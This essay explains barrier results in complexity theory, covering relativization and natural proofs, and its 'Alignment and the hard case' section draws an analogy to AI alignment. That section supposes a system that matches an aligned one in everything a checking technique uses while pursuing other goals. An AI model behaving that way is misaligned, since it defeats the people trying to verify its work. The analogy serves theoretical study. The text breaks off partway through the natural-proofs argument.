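# Barrier results: proofs that whole strategies cannot solve a problem, and whether AI alignment could have them

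## What a barrier result is

A barrier result is a theorem that no argument with a specified property can settle a specified open problem. Most known examples come from computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much time, memory or circuitry a computation needs. The most famous ones concern the field's central question, whether P equals NP. The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch gives the general form as "Technique X will not suffice to prove Y" in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Researchers often end a paper by remarking informally that their methods go no further. To make that a barrier result, someone must define the technique exactly and prove that every argument fitting the definition fails, including arguments nobody has thought of yet.

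Suppose police find a burglar's blood at a crime scene, and the two suspects are identical twins. Their standard DNA profiles are the same, so any argument from the profile that the elder twin left the blood would equally show that the younger one did. Analyzing the profile more carefully will not help, because a method that uses only facts true of both twins cannot tell them apart. A fingerprint might, since twins' fingerprints differ.

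Mathematicians prove most barriers this way, with a counter-model in place of the second twin. A counter-model is a setting in which everything an argument relies on holds but its conclusion is false. For example, people tried for some two thousand years to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. In the nineteenth century mathematicians constructed hyperbolic geometry, where the other axioms hold and the parallel postulate fails, so no such derivation can exist. In his survey *P ?= NP*, Aaronson (2017) recommends the same test for any proposed approach, which is to ask what else it would prove if it worked. If any of that is false, the approach cannot work. The counter-model need not resemble anything real. For P versus NP, it is a world in which computers can consult an imaginary device called an oracle. For the Navier–Stokes equation of fluid flow, it is an altered equation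 that Terence Tao built for the purpose.

Some barriers have no counter-model. For the natural proofs barrier, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a successful proof of a certain kind would also provide an efficient method for breaking standard cryptography. Few researchers believe such a method exists, so few expect a proof of that kind. This sort of barrier is a little weaker because it depends on an unproved assumption about cryptography.

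### P, NP and lower bounds

A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given number is prime. An algorithm solves it in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n^2 or n^3. Exponential running times, such as 2^n, grow far faster. At n = 100, n^3 is a million and 2^n is about 10^30. P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

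NP is the class of decision problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, usually in the form called 3SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of short clauses joined by AND, where each clause is an OR of up to three variables or their negations. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. No assignment works, for example, if the clauses require that at least one of a, b and c is true, that at least one is false, that a equals b and that b equals c. With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments, but checking any one takes a single pass through the formula. Formally, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time checking procedure M and a polynomial p such that the answer for input x is yes exactly when some string w, of length p(|x|), makes M accept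 the pair (x, w). For 3SAT, w is the satisfying assignment.

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers have since found thousands of other NP problems with this property, called NP-complete problems, including finding large groups of mutual friends in a social network. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checking procedure can solve the problem directly without using the proposed solution. Nobody knows whether the two classes are equal. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow called this the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

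A single algorithm would be enough to prove P = NP, but proving P ≠ NP requires showing that every polynomial-time algorithm fails. Fortnow points out that this includes every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A lower bound is a proof that a problem needs at least a certain amount of time or some other resource.

People have announced hundreds of flawed proofs of P ≠ NP. In every case Aaronson knew of, critics could reject the proof because, if it worked, it would also show that some problem already in P is hard. In the crudest version, people argue that a SAT formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments, and that any algorithm must spend at least one step rejecting each. The same argument would apply to 2SAT, the version of SAT with two variables per clause, which can be solved in linear time.

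In 2010, Vinay Deolalikar made a far more elaborate attempt to prove P ≠ NP, using statistical properties of the satisfying assignments of random 3SAT formulas. Critics replied that random XORSAT formulas, whose clauses are linear equations modulo 2, have the same properties, and XORSAT is in P. So they knew the proof contained an error before anyone had located it. XORSAT was a counter-model to only this proof, whereas a barrier result must rule out every proof of a given kind.

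### Circuits and Shannon's counting argument

Much of the work on lower bounds concerns circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates that computes a function of its inputs, and its size is the number of gates. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a decision problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length. Any polynomial-time algorithm can be converted into a family of polynomial-size circuits. Proving that some NP problem has no such family would therefore prove P ≠ NP. Circuits are also attractive to study because each is a finite diagram that a mathematician can analyze gate by gate.

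Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions are hard, meaning that only very large circuits can compute them. A function of n bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2^n possible inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. Any circuit can be built from NAND gates alone, so it is enough to count the circuits with at most T NAND gates. Each gate takes its two inputs from at most n + T places, so there are fewer than (n + T)^(2T) circuits, and each circuit computes only one function. Unless T is at least on the order of 2^n/n, there are far fewer circuits than functions. With twenty inputs, there are 2^1,048,576 functions but fewer than 2^892,500 circuits of up to 30,000 gates, so all but a tiny fraction of the functions need more than 30,000 gates.

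The argument does not identify any of them, and it gives no information about 3SAT or any other function people might care about. Lipton (2009), in *Who's Afraid of Natural Proofs?*, compares this to knowing that many thousand-digit binary numbers are prime while wanting to prove that a particular number is prime.

Progress on explicit functions has been slow. In April 2026, *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) reported that no explicit function in NP was known to need 10n gates. By November that had changed. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) re-derived a bound due to Weis that grows faster than any fixed multiple of n, and extended it to particular encodings of satisfiability. A bound that grows faster than every power of n would prove P ≠ NP, but Weis's bound is far weaker.

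### What a barrier leaves open

A barrier result is much weaker than a proof that a problem has no solution. Alan Turing proved that no program of any design can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. A barrier, by contrast, rules out only arguments that have the stated property. Lipton's example is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that the standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency (if they are consistent). Gerhard Gentzen later proved arithmetic consistent by using a principle from outside those axioms, induction along the infinite ordinal numbers up to one called epsilon-zero. The logician Alfred Tarski said this made him only very slightly more confident that arithmetic is consistent.

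The complexity barriers have a similar logical form. *Complexity Barriers as Independence* (Kolokolova, 2016) explains how logicians can formalize a barrier's techniques in a theory and then show that the theory neither proves nor refutes the open statement. These theories are deliberately weak, so such a result does not show that P versus NP is undecidable. Aaronson notes that complexity theorists already have results that go beyond each of these theories. He thinks it unlikely that P ≠ NP is independent of ordinary set theory, and says that such a finding would be unlike any independence result so far.

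Evidence that a problem is hard is different from a barrier result, and it can turn out to be wrong. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, that 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent is on the order of n log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time, so P versus NP stayed open. Even so, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of an algebraic analogue in November had brought it back to 96%. Barriers give no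 reason to change one's confidence in this way. The oracle barrier, for example, rules out the same kind of proof for both P = NP and P ≠ NP, so it has no bearing on which is true.

A long record of failure is not a barrier either. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), recalls the ancient problem of trisecting an angle with ruler and compass. For a long time people "knew" that it was impossible but had no proof and no idea what one could look like, until Pierre Wantzel proved it in 1837. The failed constructions before then were discouraging, but they did not show that the problem was impossible. Similarly, geometric complexity theory, a programme for attacking P versus NP through algebraic geometry, had yet to establish a new limit on computation as of 2017, but Aaronson knew of no barrier against it.

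### Pessimism and direction

Kolokolova describes two ways to interpret these theorems. Pessimists conclude that the questions are intrinsically hard. Optimists conclude that, since a barrier rules out proofs with a certain property, researchers should look for proofs without it. Gasarch leans toward the optimistic view, and says people want such a theorem to give them a reason to find new techniques.

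Circuit complexity has produced several barrier results. According to *Efficient adversaries* (2026), Razborov showed in the 1980s that his own approximation method, which had produced strong lower bounds for circuits without NOT gates, cannot give bounds beyond roughly n^2 once NOT gates are allowed. The natural proofs barrier followed in the 1990s and covered several more methods. Researchers later took up hardness magnification, an approach that avoids the natural proofs barrier, but another result, the locality barrier, explained why this approach also needs substantial new ideas. A pessimist could read this history as a series of failed approaches, but the barriers also influenced what researchers tried next, and Aaronson observes that they have sometimes designed new techniques specifically to evade barriers.

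Lipton says that proofs that "you cannot solve problem X by method Y" sometimes matter, and gives Gödel as a case where one did. He also repeats a story, which he does not vouch for, about Paul Cohen, who proved that the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis are independent of the usual axioms of set theory. When someone asked Cohen whether he had worried that his approach came so close to violating a known impossibility theorem, he supposedly replied, "What result?" Lipton concludes that impossibility theorems should guide people without frightening them off. One reader who had worked on lower bounds for years went further and advised colleagues not to look at barriers at all.

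Another reader's point seems more telling to me. Mathematicians already know several ways around the natural proofs barrier, but none of them looks promising for the functions of greatest interest. A barrier can save people a year of wasted work, because they can check a draft argument for the fatal property before working out its details, but it can't give them the idea they're missing.

### Alignment and the hard case

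Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Most current methods depend on human judgement, such as when people rate a system's answers or test its behaviour and correct what looks wrong. These methods work only as far as people can tell good work from bad. The hard case is aligning systems so capable that people cannot reliably check their work, unlike solutions to a satisfiability problem, which are easy to check even when they are hard to find. The analogue of a barrier result would be a theorem that no technique in some stated family can align such systems. A counter-model would be a system that matches an aligned one in everything the technique uses but pursues something else.

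## Relativization: proofs that hold with any oracle

The oldest barrier to settling P versus NP dates from 1975, a few years after Cook and Levin posed the problem. It applies to diagonalization, which was then the standard way to prove that two complexity classes differ, and to every other argument that treats programs as black boxes.

### Diagonalization

Georg Cantor invented the method to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of zeros and ones. Given any list, we can build a sequence whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first entry, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second entry, and so on. The new sequence differs from every entry in at least one digit, so it is not on the list.

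In the 1960s Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns applied the same idea to running times. Their time hierarchy theorem shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. In one version, for every k there is a decision problem that some program solves in about n^(k+1) steps but no program solves in n^k.

Ladha and Mulani (2024), in *Lecture 21*, give a short proof. List the programs M1, M2, M3 and so on that run in at most n^k steps, and list the possible inputs w1, w2, w3 and so on. Now write a program D that takes an input w_i of length n, simulates M_i on it for n^k steps, and returns the opposite answer. D disagrees with M1 on w1, with M2 on w2, and with every other program on the list somewhere, so none of them solves the problem that D solves. D itself is only slightly slower. Simulating one step of another program costs at most about n steps, so D finishes in about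 n^(k+1). With k = 2 and an input of 100 bits, D simulates 10,000 steps and takes about a million. (No algorithm can pick out exactly the programs that run in time n^k. The usual repair is to list every program and cut each one off after n^k steps.)

The same method shows that P is smaller than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. In each case D only runs the other programs and reverses their answers, and the proof uses no other fact about them.

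### The same proof with an oracle

An oracle for a set A of strings reports, in a single step, whether any given string belongs to A. P^A is the class of problems that machines with this oracle can solve in polynomial time, and NP^A is the class whose proposed solutions such machines can check in polynomial time. If A is in P, the oracle adds nothing to either class, because a machine could compute the answers in polynomial time without it. With an oracle for satisfiability (SAT), a machine can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, so P^SAT contains NP.

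The hierarchy proof still works if every program in it, including D, has the same oracle A. When the simulated program queries the oracle, D makes the same query and continues the simulation with the answer. Nothing else in the proof changes. So the time hierarchy theorem holds for every oracle, and P^A differs from EXP^A for every A.

A statement relativizes if it is true for every oracle. A proof relativizes if it still works, with only small adjustments, when every machine in it has the same arbitrary oracle. Aaronson explains that so many proofs relativize because they have one machine simulate another step by step, which still works when both have the same oracle. Even Shannon's counting argument gives a relativizing result. A computer with exponential memory can search through all functions of n bits for the first one that needs very large circuits. Some problem solvable with exponential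 memory therefore has no polynomial-size circuits, and this is still true when the machines and circuits all have the same oracle.

If a statement is false for even one oracle, it has no relativizing proof. Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, constructed computable sets A and B such that P^A = NP^A and P^B ≠ NP^B.

### An oracle that makes P and NP equal

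Using satisfiability as A probably would not make P^A equal to NP^A. P^SAT contains NP, but the NP machines get the oracle too, and complexity theorists believe that NP^SAT is larger than P^SAT. Baker and his colleagues needed an oracle so powerful that being handed a solution to check no longer helps.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. It contains NP, because a machine can try every proposed solution in turn and reuse the same memory each time. TQBF is the PSPACE problem of deciding whether a logical formula of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z..." is true. It is PSPACE-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time machine can translate any PSPACE problem into it.

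Let A be TQBF. A machine with polynomial memory can solve any problem in NP^A without the oracle. It tries each proposed solution and runs the checking procedure. Wherever the procedure would consult the oracle, the machine evaluates the quantified formula directly. The checking procedure runs in polynomial time, so these formulas have polynomial length and can be evaluated in polynomial memory. Every problem in NP^A is therefore in PSPACE. A polynomial-time machine with the oracle can solve any PSPACE problem by translating it into one quantified formula and querying the oracle. So everything in NP^A is also in P^A, and the two classes are equal.

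### An oracle that separates them

The second construction uses the set L_B of all strings 1^n (n ones) for which B contains a string of length n. For every B, L_B is in NP^B, because the proposed solution is a length-n string in B, and one query to the oracle checks it. A machine that isn't given this string has 2^n strings to search.

To make sure that no polynomial-time machine can avoid the search, the proof lists the oracle machines as M1, M2, M3 and so on, where M_i takes at most n^i steps. It then builds B in stages, dealing with one machine at each stage.

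1. At stage i, choose a length n such that 2^n is greater than n^i, and such that n exceeds the length of every string that earlier stages have dealt with.
2. Run M_i on 1^n. Whenever it queries a string whose membership is still open, answer no and keep that string out of B for good.
3. If M_i accepts, leave every string of length n out of B. The correct answer is then no.
4. If M_i rejects, put into B one string of length n that it did not query. The correct answer is then yes, and M_i still rejects, because all the answers it received are still true.

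With n = 20, M3 has time for at most 20^3 = 8,000 queries, but there are 1,048,576 strings of length 20. M3 therefore leaves at least 1,040,576 of them, over 99%, unqueried. If it rejects, adding any one of these to B makes the rejection wrong. In that time, M3 could also query a string up to 8,000 characters long, so the next stage has to use longer strings to avoid changing the oracle answers M3 received. The finished set B is sparse, with at most one string at each of a series of widely spaced lengths. Every polynomial-time machine gives a wrong answer for at least one n, so L_B is not in P^B.

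Ladha and Mulani point out that this construction is itself a diagonalization. It works because the mathematician can choose B after seeing what each machine does, which isn't possible in the original problem because it has no oracle.

### What the two oracles rule out

A relativizing proof would hold with any oracle, but P = NP with oracle A and P ≠ NP with oracle B, so no relativizing proof can settle the question. For example, a proof of P ≠ NP by diagonalization would construct a program D that reverses the answer of every polynomial-time machine, and would then have to show that the problem D solves is in NP. If that step also relied only on simulation, the whole proof would work with oracle A too, where its conclusion is false.

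Relativizing techniques also cannot prove much weaker statements, such as that some problems in NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP, need circuits of more than polynomial size. Aaronson describes an oracle due to Christopher Wilson for which every problem in NEXP has circuits of polynomial size, and every problem in NP has circuits of linear size. These circuits have gates that query the oracle.

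In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill proved that P and NP differ with probability one relative to a random oracle, where a coin toss decides whether each string belongs to the oracle. One problem that separates them is whether the oracle's first 2^n bits contain n ones in a row. Bennett and Gill conjectured that whatever holds for almost every random oracle also holds without one, which would have made their result strong evidence that P ≠ NP. The conjecture is false. For example, every problem in coNP (the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs) has an interactive proof, but this fails for a random oracle. Fortnow's 1994 paper *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* argued that nobody should have believed the conjecture, because one can design a problem to exploit the large amount of information in a random set, and an ordinary computer has no such set.

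### Making the definition precise

Ladha and Mulani call the everyday test for whether a proof relativizes "vibes based". They think its verdicts are unambiguous, but their own list suggests otherwise. They list Cook and Levin's theorem that satisfiability is NP-complete among the results that probably don't relativize, since a logical formula has no obvious place for an oracle. But Fortnow's 1994 paper describes formulas whose clauses can include the condition that a certain string belongs to an oracle A. Satisfiability for these formulas is NP^A-complete for every A, so in this form the theorem does relativize. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach ask in *Affine Relativization* (2017) whether a proof that begins "Suppose P = NP" fails to relativize just because P = NP itself fails to.

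In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani circulated a manuscript that defines a relativizing proof more strictly, as a deduction from a fixed list of axioms. *An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization*, by Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova, summarizes the theory, which combines the usual axioms of arithmetic with a description of the polynomial-time functions that goes back to Alan Cobham. In this description, the class contains some basic functions and any function built from its members by composition or a limited form of recursion. Another axiom provides a universal function, which can simulate all the others. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that Cobham picked out the real polynomial-time functions by taking the smallest class that satisfies his axioms. The 1992 theory does not require the smallest class, so its axioms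 also hold for the functions computable in polynomial time with an oracle. Its standard models are exactly the classes P^O, one for each oracle O, and P = NP can be neither proved nor disproved from its axioms.

Aydınlıoğlu and Bach's definition is easier to apply. They start from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and add a symbol O, assuming only that O is a set of strings. They then define the polynomial-time functions as those computable with O as an oracle. Ordinary complexity theory is this theory plus the axiom that O is empty. A proof relativizes if it never uses that axiom. This resolves the puzzle about "Suppose P = NP", because a proof can suppose this without using the axiom that O is empty. They also show that adding a few standard lines to a proof that a statement holds for every oracle turns it into a relativizing proof of the statement.

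For P versus NP, the choice of definition makes no practical difference, because oracles A and B rule out a relativizing proof under all of them. The definitions matter more when the goal is to allow fewer oracles. Arora and his colleagues also considered adding an axiom of local checkability, which says that a computation can be verified by inspecting small pieces of it, as Cook and Levin's proof does. Very few oracles satisfy this axiom, because each one has to lie in both NP and coNP. The resulting theory is so close to real computation that, according to Impagliazzo and his colleagues, resolving most questions inside it amounts to resolving them outright. Proving a barrier for techniques that use local checkability would therefore be about as hard as solving the original problem.

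Fortnow and Impagliazzo debated this at a conference in 1993. In *The Great Oracle Debate of 1993* (2009), Fortnow accepts that a few more techniques relativize when the oracles are restricted, but most of the known oracle constructions then no longer work. By 2009, no technique, including local checkability and algebra, had overturned any of the many unrestricted oracle results published since the debate. That is a good practical reason to keep the broader definition, although it doesn't explain why those results have held up.

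### Machines with very little memory

Oracle access is harder to define for classes that limit memory. L is the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n. NL is its nondeterministic version, in which a machine may guess and succeeds if some sequence of guesses leads it to accept. Everything in NL is also in P, and the proof is easy. A machine with so little memory has only polynomially many possible configurations, so a polynomial-time program can map them all and search for a path to an accepting one.

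When a machine with limited memory has an oracle, its definition must specify whether the tape on which it writes queries counts as memory. Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues compare the two options in *Some Observations about Relativization of Space Bounded Computations*. If the tape doesn't count, an NL machine can guess any of the 2^n strings of n bits and write it down one bit at a time without having to remember it. The stage-by-stage construction of B then gives an oracle for which NL is not contained in P, even though the containment is an elementary theorem when there is no oracle. Savitch's theorem, which limits how much memory guessing can save, also fails for some oracle under this rule, though Ladha and Mulani list it among the results that probably relativize. If the tape does count, an NL machine can ask only about strings of length about log n, so for some sets A it cannot recognize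 A even with an oracle for A.

A third rule lets the query be long but forbids the machine to guess while writing it. Hartmanis and his colleagues showed that under this rule, and also when the tape counts as memory, L = NL would imply that the two classes are equal for every oracle. Finding an oracle that separates them would therefore prove L ≠ NL.

Fortnow concluded in 1994 that most of the older examples of true theorems failing for some oracle arise because the machines lack proper access to it. One example is the linear speedup theorem, under which packing several symbols into one can make a program run faster by any constant factor. It fails with an oracle only because the usual rules do not let the machine pack its queries the same way. This problem does not affect the result of Baker and his colleagues, because a polynomial-time machine can write queries of any polynomial length.

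### Attempts to get past the barrier

Around 1990, complexity theorists proved several non-relativizing theorems about interactive proofs. This raised the question of whether oracle results were still worth having, and Allender (1990) argued in *Oracles versus proof techniques that do not relativize* that many were. By Fortnow's count in 1994, complexity theorists had proved hundreds of results since Baker, Gill and Solovay, and all relativized except some about interactive proofs.

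He was still pessimistic more than twenty years later. In *We Still Can't Beat Relativization* (2016), he wrote that the field had found no new non-relativizing techniques in 25 years, and that the few later non-relativizing results had reused the theorems about interactive proofs. He expected little more progress on complexity classes until researchers could get past relativization. Several commenters replied with a counterexample, Ryan Williams's proof that NEXP does not have polynomial-size circuits of a restricted type called ACC. One added that every known algorithm for satisfiability that beats exhaustive search fails to relativize. Dewan's *On the hardness of proving circuit lower bounds* lists Williams's result as one that avoids relativization and both of the later barriers.

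I think the commenters were right about techniques. But NEXP is a far larger class than NP, and Williams's theorem did not bring anyone close to proving P ≠ NP, so Fortnow's broader complaint still holds. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, but the next day Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of them brought a solution to P versus NP any closer.

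Diagonalization is still useful, because the barrier applies only to proofs in which every step relativizes. Williams's proof combines a hierarchy theorem with non-relativizing steps, and one of the algebraic lower bounds proved in 2026 ends with a diagonalization.

### Oracle results in 2026

Researchers use oracles mainly to decide which proofs are worth attempting. Fortnow describes a common practice of trying to prove a statement while also trying to build an oracle for which it fails. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser tried to find an oracle for which interactive proofs with private random bits form an infinite hierarchy. They failed, and working out why led them to prove that private random bits give no more power than public ones.

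A more recent example concerns quantum computers. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. IP is the class of problems for which an all-powerful prover can convince a randomized polynomial-time verifier of the right answer by exchanging messages. BQP is contained in IP, but in the known protocol the prover needs far more power than a quantum computer has. It would be much more useful if a quantum computer could act as the prover and convince an ordinary computer that its output was correct. Urmila Mahadev showed in 2018 how to do this under a cryptographic assumption, but nobody knows how to do it without one.

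Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*. They construct an oracle for which BQP is not contained in IP, however powerful the prover. The oracle encodes Forrelation, the problem of deciding whether a function f is correlated with the Fourier transform of another function g. A quantum algorithm can detect the correlation with a single query, and repeating it makes the answer reliable.

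To show that a verifier cannot do the same, Bouland and colleagues write its chance of accepting as a tree of averages and maximums. The averages represent the verifier's random messages, and the maximums represent the prover's replies, which are always the most persuasive ones available. They replace each maximum with a smooth approximation and show that weak correlations between the oracle's entries barely change the result. In Forrelation, the entries are the signs of very weakly correlated random numbers. With n = 20, no two of those numbers have a correlation above 1/1,024. So the verifier's chance of accepting is almost the same for correlated functions as for purely random ones. A diagonalization then combines these failures into a single oracle on which no verifier succeeds.

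The oracle implies that any protocol that lets an ordinary computer verify a quantum computer's answers must contain a non-relativizing step, such as Mahadev's cryptographic assumption. Anyone designing such a protocol can therefore discard ideas that would work equally well with any oracle. The oracle does not show that BQP lies outside IP, since BQP is contained in IP.

The result also settled a question Fortnow raised in his 1989 doctoral thesis, whether some oracle separates IP from MIP, the version with several provers who cannot communicate. A few months earlier, Aaronson, Anand Natarajan, Avishay Tal and Ági Villányi had shown in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (2026) that BQP is in MIP for every oracle. Forrelation therefore gives a problem that, for the new oracle, is in MIP but not in IP.

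*EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (November 2026) gives a similar oracle for quantum algorithms that never make an error, using at most three queries on each input. *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (November 2026) constructs an oracle for which P = NP but a quantum computer can prove to an ordinary one that it is doing something no ordinary computer could do efficiently. So no relativizing argument can derive P ≠ NP from a convincing demonstration of quantum advantage.

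## Natural proofs: lower bounds that would break cryptography

Since relativizing arguments could not settle P versus NP, many complexity theorists turned from programs to circuits in the early 1980s. A proof about circuits can use the wiring between the gates, which step-by-step simulation does not use, so the oracle results did not seem to apply. They planned to prove that some NP problem cannot be solved by small circuits of a restricted kind, and then to lift the restrictions gradually until the proof covered all circuits, as Williams recounts in *Non-Uniform ACC Circuit Lower Bounds* (2013).

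The first target was AC0, the class of functions computable by circuits of polynomial size and constant depth whose AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that parity is not in AC0. Andrew Yao then showed that constant-depth circuits for parity need exponentially many gates, and in 1986 Johan Håstad proved an essentially optimal bound.

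These proofs use random restrictions, which leave a few randomly chosen variables free and fix the rest to 0 or 1 by coin toss. An OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, so a gate with many inputs almost always becomes constant. For example, if an OR gate reads 20 variables and each is fixed with probability 0.9, to 0 or 1 equally often, the chance that none is fixed to 1 is 0.55^20, or about 6 in a million. AND gates behave the same way with 0 and 1 exchanged. The gates that don't become constant have few free inputs, and an OR of such narrow AND gates usually becomes so simple that an AND of narrow OR gates computes the same function. Those AND gates then merge with the AND gates in the next layer, which makes the circuit one layer shallower. After a few rounds, and after fixing a few more variables, the whole circuit is constant even though some variables are still free. Parity can't be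 constant while any variable is free, because flipping that variable changes the answer, so the circuit doesn't compute parity.

In 1987 Razborov proved that constant-depth circuits need exponential size to compute the majority of n bits, even if they can also use parity gates. Roman Smolensky proved similar bounds for circuits with gates that test divisibility by any given prime. Razborov and Rudich's theorem offers an explanation for why progress then faltered.

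### Constructive, large and useful

To show that a function is hard, a proof has to identify some property that the function has and that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich (1999), in *Natural Proofs*, examined the properties in the known proofs. They describe each function by its truth table, the list of its outputs on all 2^n inputs, and call a property natural if it meets the first two of these conditions:

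- Constructive: an algorithm can decide from the truth table, in time 2^O(n), whether a function has the property. (This means at most 2^(cn) steps for some constant c, which is polynomial in the length of the table.)
- Large: at least a 2^-O(n) share of all functions of n bits have the property.
- Useful: for large n, no function with small circuits has the property. For P versus NP, "small" means polynomial size. For a weaker result it can mean AC0 circuits.

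A natural proof contains, more or less explicitly, a property that meets all three conditions. Razborov and Rudich acknowledge that whether a published argument "contains" such a property is partly a matter of judgment, but their theorems are exact because they are about the properties themselves.

The property in the parity proof is that no restriction leaving k variables free makes the function constant, where k is a small power of n. The restriction argument shows that this property is useful against AC0. When n = 20 and k = 6, there are about 635 million ways to choose the free variables and fix the other 14, and for each one a computer only has to check whether 64 entries of the truth table are all the same. In general there are at most 3^n restrictions, so the property is constructive. It is also large, because a random function is constant on 64 given entries with probability 2^-63,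 so fewer than one function in 14 billion becomes constant under any of the 635 million restrictions.

Smolensky's proof looks less natural, because it seems to exploit a special fact about parity. If we represent functions of n bits (for odd n) as polynomials modulo 3, the polynomials of degree below n/2 form a space L with half the full dimension. Every polynomial can be written as parity times one member of L, plus another member of L. Razborov and Rudich required only that the polynomials built this way from a function f, in place of parity, form a space with at least three quarters of the full dimension. The lower bound still follows, and a computer can check the condition by calculating the rank of a matrix. For every f, at least one of f and the exclusive-or of f with parity satisfies the condition, so at least half of all functions do.

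There is a general reason why lower bounds for one function tend to spread to others. Suppose a proof assigns each function a complexity score μ, with μ at most 1 for single variables and their negations, and with μ(f AND g) and μ(f OR g) never more than μ(f) + μ(g). A high score for f then proves that f needs a large formula, meaning a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. In *Computational Complexity*, a draft of their textbook, Arora and Barak (2007) show that a high score for one function forces high scores for many:

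1. Let μ(f) = c, choose a random function g, and let h be the exclusive-or of f and g.
2. Then f is (g AND NOT h) OR (NOT g AND h), so c is at most μ(g) + μ(NOT g) + μ(h) + μ(NOT h).
3. Each of these four functions is uniformly random, although they are not independent.
4. If more than three quarters of all functions scored below c/4, some choice of g would make all four scores lower than c/4, and their sum would be less than c. So at least a quarter of all functions score c/4 or more.

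Lipton calls this the drag-along principle. He recalls that in the 1980s a famous complexity theorist circulated an attempted proof of this type, which claimed that satisfiability has more than polynomial complexity, and that it took a while to find the error. Several of his readers asked why dragging along other functions should matter, since Shannon had already shown that almost all functions are hard. They were right that largeness alone does no harm. It becomes a problem when the property is also constructive, because the property then provides an algorithm for recognizing hard functions.

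### A lower bound that becomes an attack

A pseudorandom function is an easily computed function that no efficient test can tell from a random one. More exactly, a random string, called the key or seed, selects it from a family of functions of n bits. Every function in the family has circuits of polynomial size, but no test that runs in time 2^O(n) can distinguish a randomly selected member from a truly random function, even if the test sees the whole truth table. With n = 20, choosing a truly random function takes 1,048,576 coin tosses, while choosing a key of n^3 bits takes only 8,000.

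Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build such families from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a random k-bit seed into 2k bits that look random. To evaluate the function on an n-bit input x, we apply the generator to the key and keep the left half of the result if the first bit of x is 0, or the right half if it is 1. We then apply the generator to that half, choose again using the second bit of x, and repeat for each remaining bit. The output is the first bit of the last half we keep. This takes n applications of the generator, so if the generator has polynomial-size circuits and the key has polynomial length, the function has polynomial-size circuits too.

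Now suppose someone has a property that is constructive, large and useful against polynomial-size circuits.

1. Every pseudorandom function in the family has small circuits, because an engineer could wire its key into the circuit. Since the property is useful, none of these functions has it.
2. A truly random function has the property with probability at least 2^(-cn), because the property is large.
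3. An algorithm can check the property in time 2^O(n), because it is constructive.
4. That algorithm therefore accepts random functions with probability at least 2^(-cn) and never accepts a pseudorandom one, so it is a test that the family was supposed to withstand.

The difference of 2^(-cn) is small, but it is enough to break the generator. The construction above is a binary tree with fewer than 2^n branching points. If we replace the generator's outputs with truly random strings, one branching point at a time, the pseudorandom function becomes a random one. At least one replacement must change the test's chance of accepting by at least 2^(-cn)/2^n. At that branching point, the test distinguishes an output of the generator from random bits.

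This contradicts the generator's security only if its seeds are long enough. Suppose that seeds of length k resist all attacks of time up to 2^(k^0.5), and that the test needs 2^(10n) steps. Seeds of length n^3 then resist attacks of time up to 2^(n^1.5). With n = 400, the seed has 64 million bits, the test takes 2^4,000 steps, and the generator should resist attacks of up to 2^8,000 steps. For every n above 100, the test is faster than any successful attack is supposed to be. Seeds of n^2 bits would be too short, since they are only guaranteed to resist attacks of time up to 2^n.

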